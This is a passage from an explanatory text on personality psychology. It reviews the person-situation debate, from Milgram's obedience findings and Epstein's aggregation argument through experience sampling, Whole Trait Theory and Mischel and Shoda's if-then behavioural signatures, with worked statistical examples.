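Obedience fell from 25 men in 40 to 9 in 40 when the experimenter left the room. Even a change this large can leave the men's rank order unchanged, just as the five children kept theirs when they all took coins half as often as they copied. If each man has a breaking point, and the experimenter's presence raises every breaking point by the same amount, the nine who obey when the experimenter is absent will all be among the 25 who obey when he is present.

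The same totals could also arise if the men's rank order changed with the situation. Some men might obey only when an authority is watching, while a few might resist a man who stands over them but finish a job they have been trusted to do alone. One would expect such changes if, in shard theory's terms, different contexts activated different values. If the two groups of men were alike to begin with, at least 16 in 40 would have acted differently in the other condition, and as many as 24 might have acted the same. Milgram used different men in each condition, so his results cannot show which account is right.

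In Milgram's original obedience experiment, 26 men obeyed and 14 refused under the same pressure, so the situation alone did not decide what each man did. But each man took part only once, so we can't tell whether a refusal came from a lasting independence of mind or from something that had happened that morning.

### Situation experiments under later scrutiny

Haslam and colleagues report that attempts to replicate Milgram's obedience experiments have had mixed results, and that archival researchers have found troubling discrepancies between the published procedure and what took place. Milgram also designed his conditions one by one, often with only 20 or 40 people in each, and ran them at different times. Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues tried to fix the last problem by varying the distances within a single experiment. They found that participants obeyed more when the authority was physically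 closer, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported. The effect of the experimenter's presence therefore seems better supported than the exact rates of obedience.

The evidence for another classic finding is weaker. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had found nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers had trouble replicating this result, although many other studies have found that good moods increase helping. The entry also mentions serious concerns about Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, and notes that some people have called for its removal from textbooks.

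Richard Philpot and colleagues examined 219 security camera recordings of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. This is consistent with the laboratory studies, which measured how likely each person was to help. An average of 3.76 people intervened out of about 16 present, so most individual bystanders did not. A crowd can make each member less likely to help without leaving the victim worse off. In the laboratory figures, for example, each of five listeners has a 31% chance of going for help. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them goes is 84%, almost the same as for a single listener who thinks nobody else can hear.

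A large project in 2015 repeated a sample of published psychology studies, and only about a quarter of the social psychology experiments replicated, according to the blog Replication Index. We therefore cannot presume that experiments on situations are more reliable than research on traits, although this result does not show which of the classic experiments are sound.

### Traits and the course of a life

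Defenders of traits also looked beyond single acts in a laboratory. In *The Power of Personality* (2007), Brent Roberts and colleagues reviewed studies that measured people's traits and then followed them for years. They found that traits predicted mortality, divorce and success at work about as well as two widely accepted predictors, socioeconomic status and cognitive ability. For mortality, the average correlation was .09 for conscientiousness, .06 for cognitive ability and .02 for socioeconomic status.

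A correlation of .09 is much smaller than the coefficient Mischel found disappointing. In the binomial display, it means that if half of a group die during a study, about 45% of the more conscientious half die, compared with about 55% of the less conscientious half. People would care about a difference this large if a medicine produced it. These results also meet Mischel's original condition, because they relate conscientiousness to death rather than to answers on another questionnaire. They do not show how conscientiousness is connected with survival; for example, a careful driver who never sees a doctor could have the same life expectancy as a reckless driver who takes every pill on time.

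In a 2019 project, Christopher Soto tested how well such findings replicate. He retested 78 associations between traits and life outcomes in large samples, with the analyses planned in advance. About 87% of the associations were statistically significant in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as in the original studies. Social psychology experiments have replicated far less well, though the comparison is not quite fair because Soto had picked associations that were already well established. He also measured most of the outcomes by survey, at the same time as the traits. A person who likes to think of herself as responsible may describe both her character and her life that way, and Mischel had set aside correlations of that kind in 1968.

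## Repeated measurement and the recovery of traits

Early studies of traits typically compared them with behaviour observed only once or a few times. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that such studies would yield low correlations even if traits were real. How friendly a woman is on a Tuesday morning depends on how friendly she generally is, but also on how she slept and whether she is late. These other influences change from day to day, so averaging her behaviour over a month largely cancels them out and shows her general level. Epstein therefore thought that traits would predict averages over many occasions, and that psychologists should never have expected them to predict single acts.

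### Epstein's daily records

Epstein borrowed his method from test construction. Test makers can check whether a long exam is reliable by scoring the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions separately and seeing whether pupils keep the same rank order on both halves. Epstein treated each day as a question. In the first of his four studies, which Krahe describes, participants recorded their emotions for a month. Their ratings of six pleasant emotions on the first day correlated .36 on average with their ratings on the second. When Epstein averaged each person's ratings across the odd days and across the even days, the two averages correlated .88.

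In the second study, a peer recorded each participant's impulsive and sociable behaviour for 14 days. The third study used objective measures, such as heart rate and borrowing a pencil from the tutor, over 12 days. In both studies, stability rose with the number of days. In the fourth, Epstein averaged a wide range of behaviour over 14 days and found that the averages correlated substantially with scores on standard personality questionnaires. This result is the most relevant to Mischel's review, which was about the link between questionnaires and conduct.

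Two days of data could be badly misleading. In the first study, self-punishment on day one correlated −.04 with self-punishment on day two, while the tendency to discharge tension correlated .81, so the first would have looked like pure chance and the second like a strong habit. When Epstein averaged over the month, the correlations for most measures were between .70 and .90. He also calculated a separate reliability for each participant. For pleasant emotions these still ranged from .13 to .95, so some people may have no steady level of cheerfulness that a month of records could reveal.

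### Why averages correlate more strongly

Suppose that a person's score on one occasion is the sum of a steady level and a chance deviation, which has nothing to do with her level or with the deviations on other days. Let the variance of the scores in a group be 1, and let r be the share that comes from differences in steady level. Two single occasions then correlate r, because the steady level is all they have in common. If we average over k occasions, the variance of the steady levels stays at r, but the variance due to chance shrinks from 1 − r to (1 − r)/k. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

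r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Psychologists call the right-hand side the Spearman-Brown formula and have used it since the early twentieth century. For single occasions that correlate .20, it gives:

| Occasions in each average (k) | Calculation | Correlation between averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 / 1.00 | .20 |
| 5 | 1.00 / 1.80 | .56 |
| 25 | 5.00 / 5.80 | .86 |

The formula fits Epstein's data on pleasant emotions closely. Starting from his .36 for single days, it predicts about .89 for averages of 14 days, and he found .88.

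Averaging cannot create a trait where there is none, since if r is zero for single occasions, it is also zero for averages over any number of occasions. Nor does averaging make single acts more predictable. If single occasions correlate .20, someone who knew everyone's steady level exactly could still predict behavior on one occasion with a correlation of only √.20, or about .45. Diener and Larsen warn that one study may report a larger correlation than another merely because the researchers averaged over more occasions.

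### Averaging over different acts

Epstein mostly averaged the same measure over many days. Researchers can also average over different acts that are supposed to express the same trait, but the result then depends on which acts they choose. In a 1980 study by David Buss and Kenneth Craik, people reported how often they had performed each of 100 dominant acts. Scores on dominance questionnaires correlated only between .10 and .20 with single acts. A total of the 25 acts that judges had rated most typical of dominance correlated between .31 and .67 with two standard questionnaires, and the correlations fell steadily as the acts in the total became less typical.

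Debbie Moskowitz watched children for eight weeks and recorded five behaviours for dominance, such as giving commands, and five for dependency, such as seeking help. For dominance, the total of four behaviours predicted the fifth better than any of the four did alone. The dependency behaviours showed little coherence even after averaging. Children who often sought help did not reliably show more of the other signs of dependency, so calling all five "dependency" may have been a mistake.

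Thomas Monson and colleagues objected in 1982 that a trait measure may correlate with a total of several behaviours because it predicts just one of them. Suppose a sociability questionnaire predicts who goes to parties but not who chats to neighbours, phones relatives or talks on trains. It will still correlate with a total of all four, and we might take this as evidence of broad sociability when there is only a taste for parties. Monson and colleagues showed that once a set of behaviours contains one that a trait measure predicts well, adding others does not improve the correlation. They thought psychologists should try to find out when single acts are predictable instead of averaging over many acts.

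### The Carleton study

Walter Mischel and Philip Peake accepted in 1982 that averaging makes measurements of behavior more reliable. They objected that Epstein's month of records from people's lives showed temporal stability, whereas the issue in 1968 was consistency across situations.

Their evidence came from 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. Students at the college had first named the behaviours and settings they considered relevant to conscientiousness and friendliness, which partly meets Allport's complaint that Hartshorne and May had decided for the children which acts belonged together. According to Mischel, the study repeatedly sampled conscientiousness over a semester in the classroom, the dormitory, the library and other places. Students kept much the same rank order within one type of situation, and averaging over occasions made it considerably more stable. The order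 changed a good deal between different types of situation, and averaging did little to reduce that change.

An invented example shows how both results can be true of the same students. Suppose that 10% of the variance in single acts of conscientiousness comes from students' general level, and 20% from lasting habits that belong to one situation, such as being careful with library books but not with laundry. The other 70% is peculiar to the occasion. The correlations are then:

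| Comparison | One occasion in each | Average of 25 occasions in each |
|---|---|---|
| Library in March with library in May | .30 | .91 |
| Library with dormitory | .10 | .30 |

Averaging over occasions removes chance deviations but not students' lasting habits about books and laundry, so in this example the correlation between library and dormitory can never exceed .33, however long the researcher watches. A higher correlation requires averaging over situations as well. If we compare students' averages over ten kinds of situation with their averages over ten other kinds, again with 25 occasions in each, the correlation is .81.

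A general level of conscientiousness, which accounts for only a tenth of the variance in single acts, therefore shows up very clearly in a broad enough average. Mischel and Peake objected to averaging because it erases the habits, which in the example account for twice as much of the variance. They also reported that students who thought of themselves as consistent tended to be stable over time within situations, but varied no less than other students across types of situation. People may believe in their own broad traits partly because they notice that they behave the same way each time they are in a familiar situation, such as the library.

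Two later reanalyses of the Carleton data, by James Conley and by Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson, found substantially higher consistency than Mischel and Peake had. Krahe takes them as evidence that averaging improves consistency as well as stability. The two camps may disagree more about what to call consistency than about the students, because the invented students have a consistency of .30 or .81 depending on how many situations go into each average. Mischel was more interested in the stability within each situation, because it suggested that the variation between situations might be regular too. He and Shoda later reanalysed the Carleton students' profiles to check this.

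### Stability and consistency in the same students

Diener and Larsen's six-week study of students with alarm watches allows a direct comparison, because the students reported many feelings in several kinds of situation. The table gives the results for work and recreation, with about 28 reports per student in each. Diener and Larsen corrected all the figures for unreliability by estimating what the correlations would be without measurement error.

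| Rating | Three-week stability at work | Three-week stability in recreation | Work with recreation, averages | Work with recreation, single occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with life | .91 | .93 | .98 | .67 |
| Pleasant feelings | .58 | .83 | .77 | .11 |
| Productive | .75 | .69 | .19 | .01 |
| Sociable | .29 | .64 | .01 | .00 |

The results for pleasant feelings are what Epstein would have expected. A student's cheerfulness during one hour of work barely predicted their cheerfulness during one hour of leisure, but students who were more cheerful at work on average were also more cheerful in their free time. Feelings of productivity follow the Carleton pattern. Students who felt productive at work in the first three weeks mostly felt productive at work in the next three, and the same was true of recreation, but students who felt productive in one setting were hardly more likely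 than others to feel productive in the other. This may be because people mean different things by feeling productive at a desk and on a tennis court.

Diener and Larsen found that, across 32 ratings, those that were more stable over time were also more consistent between situations, with a correlation of .81. They took this as evidence against Mischel's explanation that behaviour is stable because the rewards in each situation stay the same, and inconsistent because people notice that rewards differ between situations. If stability came entirely from the environment, they argued, it would be hard to see why the feelings that change least over time also change least between situations. This is a reasonable argument that something internal and general underlies mood and life satisfaction. It is less convincing for conduct, since the correlation describes a tendency across ratings and productivity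 is an exception.

Some people were also more consistent than others. On every rating that Diener and Larsen reported, students whose feelings changed little between work and recreation also tended to change little between company and solitude. A single figure for a group's consistency therefore combines students who are nearly the same everywhere with others who vary more.

### Experience sampling

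Psychologists now use the term "experience sampling" for studies like Diener and Larsen's, in which a device repeatedly prompts people to report what they are doing or feeling. Participants do not have to remember a typical week, so they have less opportunity to make their experiences seem more orderly than they were.

William Fleeson used the method to study behaviour that expresses the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect), broad traits that many psychologists regard as the best candidates for general dimensions of personality. At each prompt, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how well each trait described their current behaviour. Each rating measures a state, which has the same content as a trait but is much briefer. For example, a shy man telling a long story at dinner is in a highly extraverted state.

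Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* reported that the typical participant showed nearly every level of every trait over two to three weeks. People's behaviour varied about as much as their emotions, which people expect to come and go. Their weekly averages could still correlate at about .9, as Fleeson found, as long as each person's states spread around a different centre, even if the spreads overlapped almost completely.

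The Spearman-Brown formula shows that even slight consistency between single reports can produce correlations this high. Someone who reports five times a day for a week makes 35 reports. If two single reports correlated only .20, averages of 35 reports would correlate .90.

*How Stable, Really?* (Gori, Dewey and colleagues, 2022) reports on two American students, called Bob and Alice. For about a week, a hand-held computer prompted them roughly twice an hour, twelve hours a day, to rate their personality and mood "right now" on a scale from 1 to 100. The standard deviation of Bob's personality ratings was 12.8 on average, compared with 9.3 for his mood, and Alice's figures were 14.4 and 13.2. Both students' personality ratings fluctuated at least as much as their moods, much as in Fleeson's larger samples, though two students are too few to generalize from.

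How much of the variation lies within people depends on what they report. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people account for 48% of the variance in extraverted states and 58% in agreeable ones, so about half of the variation is within people. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports that differences between people accounted for 54% to 67% of the variance in experiences but only 31% to 55% in behaviours. These results fit Diener and Larsen's suspicion in 1984 that feelings are more consistent than behaviour.

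People also differ in how much they vary, and Fleeson found that these differences are stable. Among the older adults, weekly averages of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated .93 to .96 from one week to the next, and the amount of fluctuation correlated .67 to .82. Fleeson also found that people whose extraversion varied more reacted more strongly to cues in the situation. This lasting difference is not visible in an average, since two people can be equally extraverted overall while only one of them becomes livelier in lively company.

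### Questionnaires and observers

If traits are tendencies that appear in a person's average behaviour, trait questionnaires should predict that average. In 2009 Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined more than 20,000 reports of behaviour from 15 experience-sampling studies conducted over eight years. Participants first described themselves on an ordinary trait questionnaire and then rated their recent behaviour several times a day. Questionnaire scores correlated between .42 and .56 with people's average behaviour on the corresponding trait.

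These figures are compatible with the .30 that Mischel had found typical, because the same questionnaire can correlate weakly with a single report of behaviour and fairly strongly with an average of many. If a questionnaire correlates .50 with people's long-run averages, and two single reports by the same people correlate .36, as on Epstein's first two days, then the questionnaire should correlate .50 × √.36, or .30, with a single report.

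Fleeson and Gallagher's results leave two doubts. Participants both filled in the questionnaire and reported their own behaviour, so a woman who thinks of herself as outgoing may rate herself as outgoing at every prompt, whatever she has been doing. Participants also faced different situations, because they were going about their own lives. Someone whose job consists of meetings and sales calls will report more extraverted behaviour every week than a night watchman, even if the two would behave identically in the same room.

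Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, addressed both doubts. They brought 97 people into the laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions, and 183 observers rated their behaviour. Individual differences in average behaviour were again highly consistent, with correlations of about .80. The observers also confirmed that most of the variability was within individuals, so people do not merely imagine that they change from hour to hour.

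Fleeson and Law concluded that the consistency came from the participants and not from the situations they encountered. The laboratory controlled what people encountered, so their jobs and social circles don't seem to explain the consistency. But a participant's average could also be stable because the same kinds of session recur and the participant responds to each kind in their own way, like the girl who copies on every test and never touches money. A stricter test for a general level would compare people's averages in one kind of session with their averages in another, as in the comparison of library and dormitory.

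### Whole Trait Theory

Fleeson argued in 2004 that situationists were right about what people do at a given moment and that trait theorists were right about how people behave on average. This leaves open what a trait is. Buss and Craik had used trait terms only as summaries. On their account, calling a man dominant means that he has performed many dominant acts, but doesn't explain why he performed them. Jack Block complained that this gave up on explanation, which was part of personality psychology's purpose.

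In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) propose that a trait has a descriptive part and an explanatory part. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's states, such as how often she acts at each level of extraversion. The explanatory part is the social-cognitive mechanisms that produce those states, such as her goals, beliefs and the way she interprets events.

A student comes into a seminar where nobody is talking. If he sees the silence as a chance to impress the teacher, and wants to, he may speak at length, a 6 on the scale of extraverted states. If he thinks everyone is waiting to judge him, he may say nothing, a 1 or a 2. His scores from a few weeks of such moments make up his distribution. A classmate who more often wants attention, or more often expects a friendly reception, will have a distribution with a higher centre. We can call her more extraverted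 without assuming that she also has a quantity of extraversion inside her that makes her talk.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme's theory keeps traits but explains them by the kind of process that critics of traits proposed. In 1973, Mischel suggested that psychologists study how people interpret situations, what they expect and what they want, because these would explain why behaviour changes with the situation. Fleeson and Jayawickreme use similar processes to explain why people differ on average. A shard theorist could accept most of this, since a distribution of states can have more than one source.

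Experience sampling supports the descriptive part of the theory well, but the explanatory part has weaker support because a distribution of states does not show what produced it. If researchers infer a person's goals from behaviour and then use those goals to explain the same behaviour, the explanation can never fail, so they have to measure goals and interpretations separately. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* includes such measures, and differences between people account for only 11% to 25% of the variance in how its participants perceived their situations. Interpretations evidently change a great deal from one situation to the next, so the theory cannot treat them as fixed habits.

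### What averages and self-reports leave out

Mischel and Shoda compare a person's average behavior to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, and the difference calls for an explanation. But a meteorologist who studied only such averages would learn little about the processes that change the weather and could not forecast tomorrow's. Mischel and Shoda accept that people differ in their average behavior, but they object to treating all the variation around those averages as error.

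Replacing the average with a whole distribution does not fully answer this objection. Suppose Nora rates her extraversion at 6 at each of ten parties and at 2 in each of ten seminars, while Tom does the reverse. Both have ten ratings of 6 and ten of 2, so they have the same distribution, with an average of 4. They are therefore equally extraverted and equally variable according to the descriptive half of Whole Trait Theory. But the distribution leaves out that Tom is the more extraverted of the two in seminars, which anyone choosing between them as a seminar partner would want to know.

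Lakey describes a study of Dutch and Italian students in which general differences between people, differences between situations, and individual reactions to particular situations each accounted for about 12% of the variance in the Big Five. In a second Dutch study, which included reports by peers, general differences and individual reactions each accounted for about 20%. On these figures, someone who averages over situations to measure people's general level of a trait discards about as much information about individuals as they keep, though some of the discarded information may be specific to the day.

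Self-reports of states can be hard to interpret even when people make them on the spot. A rating of 5 for extraversion could mean that someone chaired a meeting, told jokes or sang on a bus. It may also depend on a private standard, because a quiet person might give herself a 5 for two remarks in a seminar. To check whether such habits explained their results, Diener and Larsen measured how each student used the numbers on the scale and how much each wanted to make a good impression, then removed the influence of both. The stability of pleasant feelings fell only from .79 to .76. This makes reports of mood more credible, but people have more reason to misreport conduct, especially dishonest conduct.

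A state rating also explains little about behaviour without a record of the situation. Gori and colleagues collected up to 24 ratings a day but did not record what was happening at the time, so we know that Alice's extraversion rose and fell but not whether it rose whenever she was among friends. Finding out whether a person's changes follow a pattern requires observers who record both what the person did and what had just happened to them.

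## Observation of stable if-then patterns

In a study published in 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright had observers keep such records at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Over six weeks, the observers unobtrusively watched each child for an average of 167 hours, or about four hours a day. They recorded each child's behavior and what someone else had just done to the child. The researchers were looking for if-then signatures, stable if-then patterns that distinguish a person from others in the same situations.

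*Integrative Science of the Person* reports that the most common correlation between situations in Theodore Newcomb's 1920s camp study was about zero, and that this shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become a social psychologist.

Mischel and Shoda point out that Newcomb, like Hartshorne and May, had defined situations by places and activities, such as dining halls and arithmetic tests. But a boy may be teased in one woodworking class and praised in the next. Even if he behaves the same way in every woodworking class, we learn little about what he will do elsewhere. If he reacts badly to teasing, we can expect him to react that way wherever people tease him. Shoda and colleagues therefore defined situations by their psychological features, that is, by what they mean to the person in them.

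### Five situations at the camp

To find out which features of a situation mattered to the children, the researchers asked campers and staff to say everything they could about particular children. People often qualified their descriptions with conditions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The researchers grouped similar conditions and found that they differed mainly in whether the interaction was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was a child or an adult counsellor. They then chose five situations that occurred in many places and that observers could record objectively.

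| | Another child | An adult |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | Teases, provokes or threatens the child | Warns the child; gives the child a time-out |
| Pleasant | Approaches the child in a friendly way | Praises the child |

A child in time-out could not take part in the group's activity for a while. For each situation, the researchers calculated how often a child responded with a particular kind of behaviour, such as verbal aggression or compliance.

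### How to compute profile stability

Suppose that during the summer other children tease a boy called Max 40 times. We divide these occasions into two separate samples of 20, and do the same with his warnings, time-outs, friendly approaches and praise. In the first sample, Max responds to teasing with verbal aggression on 10 of the 20 occasions, a rate of 50%. If the average rate among the campers is 30% and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, his standardised score is

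(Max's rate − average rate) / standard deviation = (50 − 30) / 20 = 1

A score of 0 would mean that Max responds to teasing about as aggressively as the average camper. Comparing each child with the average is necessary because nearly all children insult people more when teased than when praised. Without this comparison, every child would seem to have a stable pattern, but it would be the same for everyone.

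Max's five scores make up his profile. We calculate one profile from each sample of occasions and correlate the two.

| Situation | Score in first sample | Distance from his average | Score in second sample | Distance from his average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child teases | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult warns | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Adult gives time-out | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
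| Child approaches | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Adult praises | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 1. The squared distances add up to 1.5 in the first sample and 1 in the second, so the correlation, which is Max's profile stability, is 1/√(1.5 × 1), or about .82.

Max's average score is 1 in both samples, so he is more verbally aggressive than most campers overall. This doesn't affect his profile stability, because the calculation subtracts his own average. If he scored one point lower in every situation, his overall aggression would be average for the camp, and his profile stability would still be .82. The honesty studies correlated two situations across many children, whereas profile stability correlates two samples of one child's behavior across many situations.

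If children differed only in their general level of aggression, what remained after these subtractions would be random. Some children would have similar profiles in both samples by chance, but others would have opposite ones, so the average profile stability would be about zero.

### Results for the children

Mischel and Shoda illustrate the method with the verbal aggression of two campers. Child 9 was far more aggressive than average after a warning from an adult (a score above 2), but less aggressive than average when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the other children, when another child approached in a friendly way, and not especially aggressive after a warning. Profile stability was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, the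 two were similar in overall verbal aggressiveness, so a counsellor who knew only their averages would have had no reason to handle them differently.

The averages for the whole group are more important than these two examples:

| Behaviour | Mean stability, all five situations | Mean stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
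| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | could not be computed | .32 |

All four averages for the five situations were significantly above zero, so the variation in children's behaviour was not just noise around a general level. The researchers could not compute an average for physical aggression across all five situations, because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise.

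Verbal aggression and compliance were just as stable when the researchers compared only the three unpleasant situations (teasing, warnings and time-outs), so a child who reacted strongly to warnings but not to teasing tended to do so again. This is a harder test than comparing all five situations, where a child's profile might be stable merely because unpleasant treatment in general affects him more than it affects others.

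Mischel and Shoda describe the correlations for the three situations as essentially as high as those for five. This is true of verbal aggression and compliance, but the correlation for whining fell from .28 with five situations to .08 with three. Children's whining may have depended mostly on whether an interaction was pleasant. For prosocial talk, the two correlations are almost identical, but only the one across five situations is statistically significant, because a correlation across three points varies more by chance.

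Whining and prosocial talk might have shown more stable patterns in other situations. Mischel and Shoda warn that behaviour will not vary meaningfully across situations that matter to the researcher but not to the people in them. The warning is sensible, but it could excuse any failure to find a signature, since a defender can always reply that the critic should try different situations. The camp study is less open to this objection because its researchers chose the situations in advance from the children's own descriptions.

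### How large is .47?

A profile stability of .47 is not directly comparable with the .20 to .30 of Mischel's personality coefficient. The coefficient often involved single acts, while each point in a camper's profile summarises many occasions. Epstein's argument that averaging over occasions makes measures more reliable applies to signatures as much as to traits.

The invented Carleton students show how much this matters. Their habits in particular situations accounted for 20% of the variance in single acts, and influences peculiar to the occasion for 70%. The profile correlation removes their general level, so with k occasions of each situation in each sample, the average profile stability should be about

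.20 / (.20 + .70/k)

Estimated profile stability is .22 for one occasion, .59 for five and .88 for 25, so the same habits could produce low or high stability depending on how long the researcher watched. The camp results show that if-then patterns exist in children's verbal aggression, but the stability of .47 does not measure how much of their conduct the patterns explain.

Distinct profiles also limit cross-situational consistency. If Child 9 is more aggressive than Child 28 after warnings but less aggressive after friendly approaches, their rank order reverses between the situations. Shoda showed in 1990 that the more people have such stable patterns, the less consistency across situations we should expect. Low consistency could thus result partly from orderly behaviour, as Mischel suspected in 1968 but could not then demonstrate.

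### Students who saw themselves as consistent

Most people think that they and their friends have fairly consistent characters, although people's behavior correlates only weakly across situations. In 1974 Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed that a trait applies to some people and not to others. If so, someone who thinks of herself as consistently conscientious should behave that way across situations, even if the group as a whole is inconsistent.

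The Carleton College study contradicted this prediction, because students who saw themselves as consistent were more stable within situations but no more consistent across them. In 1995 Mischel and Shoda used the same data to compute the students' profile stabilities for conscientiousness. The average was close to .5 among those who saw themselves as consistent and negligible among the others. Mischel and Shoda concluded that people who feel consistent are noticing a real regularity in their behaviour, though researchers had been looking for a different one.

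This interpretation is plausible, but the reanalysis adds less new evidence than it seems to, because the earlier results already implied much of what it found. If two groups are equally consistent across situations, and one is more stable within each situation, then that group must have more stable differences between situations, which is what profile stability measures. The reanalysis also did not examine what the students had noticed about themselves. A student might call himself consistent because he is always early for class, without being aware of any pattern across settings.

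Students who saw themselves as inconsistent showed almost no stable if-then pattern in conscientiousness, which is a problem for the view that everybody has an if-then signature. They may have had patterns that did not appear in the situations studied, or their conduct may have been erratic.

### Few situations and uneven records

Five situations are very few for a correlation. If a child's two profiles were unrelated and the scores followed bell curves, the correlation would still reach .49 about one time in five, and .89 about one time in fifty. With only three situations, it would reach .89 about one time in seven. Child 28's profile stability is therefore weak evidence that this child had a signature. Child 9's is better evidence, although among dozens of children we would expect one or two correlations that high by luck.

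The group averages are much more reliable, because chance variation tends to cancel out across children. If each child's profiles were unrelated, the average profile stability of 50 children over five situations would rarely be more than .14 from zero. The averages for verbal aggression and compliance are far above this, but the .19 for prosocial talk is only just above it. We can be confident that many of the children had stable patterns of verbal aggression, but not about which ones did.

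Children also do not encounter situations equally often. A boy may face teasing 50 times but receive praise only five times. If his true rate of some behaviour is 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 7 percentage points for 50 occasions and 22 points for five. One badly measured situation can change the shape of a whole profile, so a child whose pattern looks unstable may just have too few observations in some situations. These uneven counts and the small number of situations both make it risky to rank children by how stable their profiles are.

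The patterns may also not generalize to other settings, because both samples of occasions came from one summer, in which the children lived with much the same companions and counsellors. Child 9 may have reacted badly to warnings in general, or only to warnings from a counsellor he or she disliked. In the second case, the pattern would be real but specific to that relationship, and it might vanish at the next camp. Testing whether the patterns generalize would require profiles from two settings with different people.

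The campers also differed from ordinary schoolchildren. Macmillan describes them as having emotional disturbances, and a grant summary on Grantome refers to a research population with social adjustment problems. Such children may react more strongly to a warning or an insult, and may differ from one another more, than other children do. They are probably also aggressive more often, which gives researchers more behaviour to analyse. Average aggression might be lower in an ordinary school, and it was important to look for signatures in other groups.

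### Coaches and conversations

*Behavioral signatures at the ballpark* (2009) reports a test with adults, in which observers unobtrusively recorded how youth baseball coaches behaved in half-innings when their team was winning, losing or roughly level. Most coaches had stable and distinctive patterns in how much they supported and instructed the children. This is good evidence that signatures are not confined to troubled children. The situations were also defined objectively, since the score does not depend on the coach's opinion. However, each profile had only three points, so a third of coaches would reach a correlation of .5 by chance.

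The study also examined how much the young players liked their coach. The overall amounts of support, punishment and instruction explained little of the variation, but some if-then patterns were related to it, such as being supportive when winning or punitive when losing. Being punitive when winning or supportive when losing was not significantly related to the players' attitudes. The children apparently judged a coach partly by when he was supportive or punitive, which a season-long average would not show.

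In 2008 Marc Fournier and colleagues looked for signatures in adults' everyday conversations. For 20 days, participants recorded whether they had been dominant, submissive, agreeable or quarrelsome during their social interactions. The researchers defined each situation by how the other person had seemed to behave, for example agreeable and dominant, or quarrelsome and submissive. *Beyond trait models of self-criticism and self-compassion* (Zuroff, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) reports that Fournier's team found stable signatures, and that traits accounted for about half of the variability in behaviour. The rest came from signatures and from the effects that situations have on everyone.

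These participants reported both their own behaviour and their partners'. If a man tends to see other people as quarrelsome whenever he has been quarrelsome himself, his reports will show a stable if-then pattern even if his partners were friendly. The camp study avoided this problem because observers recorded the behaviour of both people in each interaction.

Zuroff and colleagues applied the idea to self-criticism. They asked young adults about eight areas of life, including finances, physical appearance and close friendships, rather than about external situations. They calculated signatures with the same subtraction as Lakey's person-by-situation effect, so one person's signature might include being unusually self-critical about money. Across the measures, differences in people's general level accounted for 29% to 46.5% of the variance, and signatures accounted for 13.7% to 26%. Signatures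 also predicted how good or bad people felt about each area, beyond what their general level predicted.

Zuroff and colleagues asked several questions about each area, so a single careless answer cannot explain these patterns. But participants answered everything in one session, so it is unknown whether they would show the same pattern a month later. Many studies that report large person-by-situation effects share this weakness.

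### Resemblance as a trigger

Researchers at the camp and the baseball field waited for situations to occur. In laboratory experiments, they can create the situation, which makes it easier to tell what a person is reacting to. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* (Andersen, Tuskeviciute and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which a new person resembles someone important to the participant, such as a parent or close friend.

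In one example, a new colleague has the same loud laugh and fondness for mystery novels as your older brother, whom you adore. You like the colleague at once, and you doubt yourself when you disagree with him, but not when you disagree with anyone else at work. Neither a general lack of confidence nor the workplace explains this. In the experiments, participants believed they had learned things about a new person that they actually knew only about someone the new person resembled. The effect on memory could last for weeks, and cues that participants did not consciously notice could also trigger the process.

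These experiments explain how two people can respond differently to the same stranger, and why each might respond the same way again. They do not measure profile stability, which would require the same participants to meet several kinds of stranger on several occasions. The experiments also give reason to expect that some signatures will be highly individual, since one participant may be responding to a stranger's resemblance to their brother. A researcher's list of situations for all participants, such as teasing and praise, cannot include that resemblance.

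### Measuring the patterns in daily life

Zuroff and colleagues remark that signatures have generated less research than one might expect. One obstacle is that psychologists have never agreed on how to describe situations. Rauthmann and Sherman (2016), in *Situation Change*, distinguish cues, such as the place and the people present, from characteristics, the meanings people attach to them. A woman who walks home from the gym passes through three places, but she may stay in one psychological situation if she spends the whole time planning dinner.

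Many recent studies ask participants to rate characteristics. A common set is called DIAMONDS, after eight qualities including duty (whether work needs to be done), sociality and positivity. Researchers can then estimate how strongly each person's state depends on each quality:

state = person's usual level + slope × (rating of the situation − person's average rating) + chance

Suppose Nora's extraversion rises by half a point for every extra point of sociality, a slope of .5, while Tom's stays the same, a slope of 0. Researchers call this slope a contingency. It describes an if-then pattern in which the "if" is a matter of degree.

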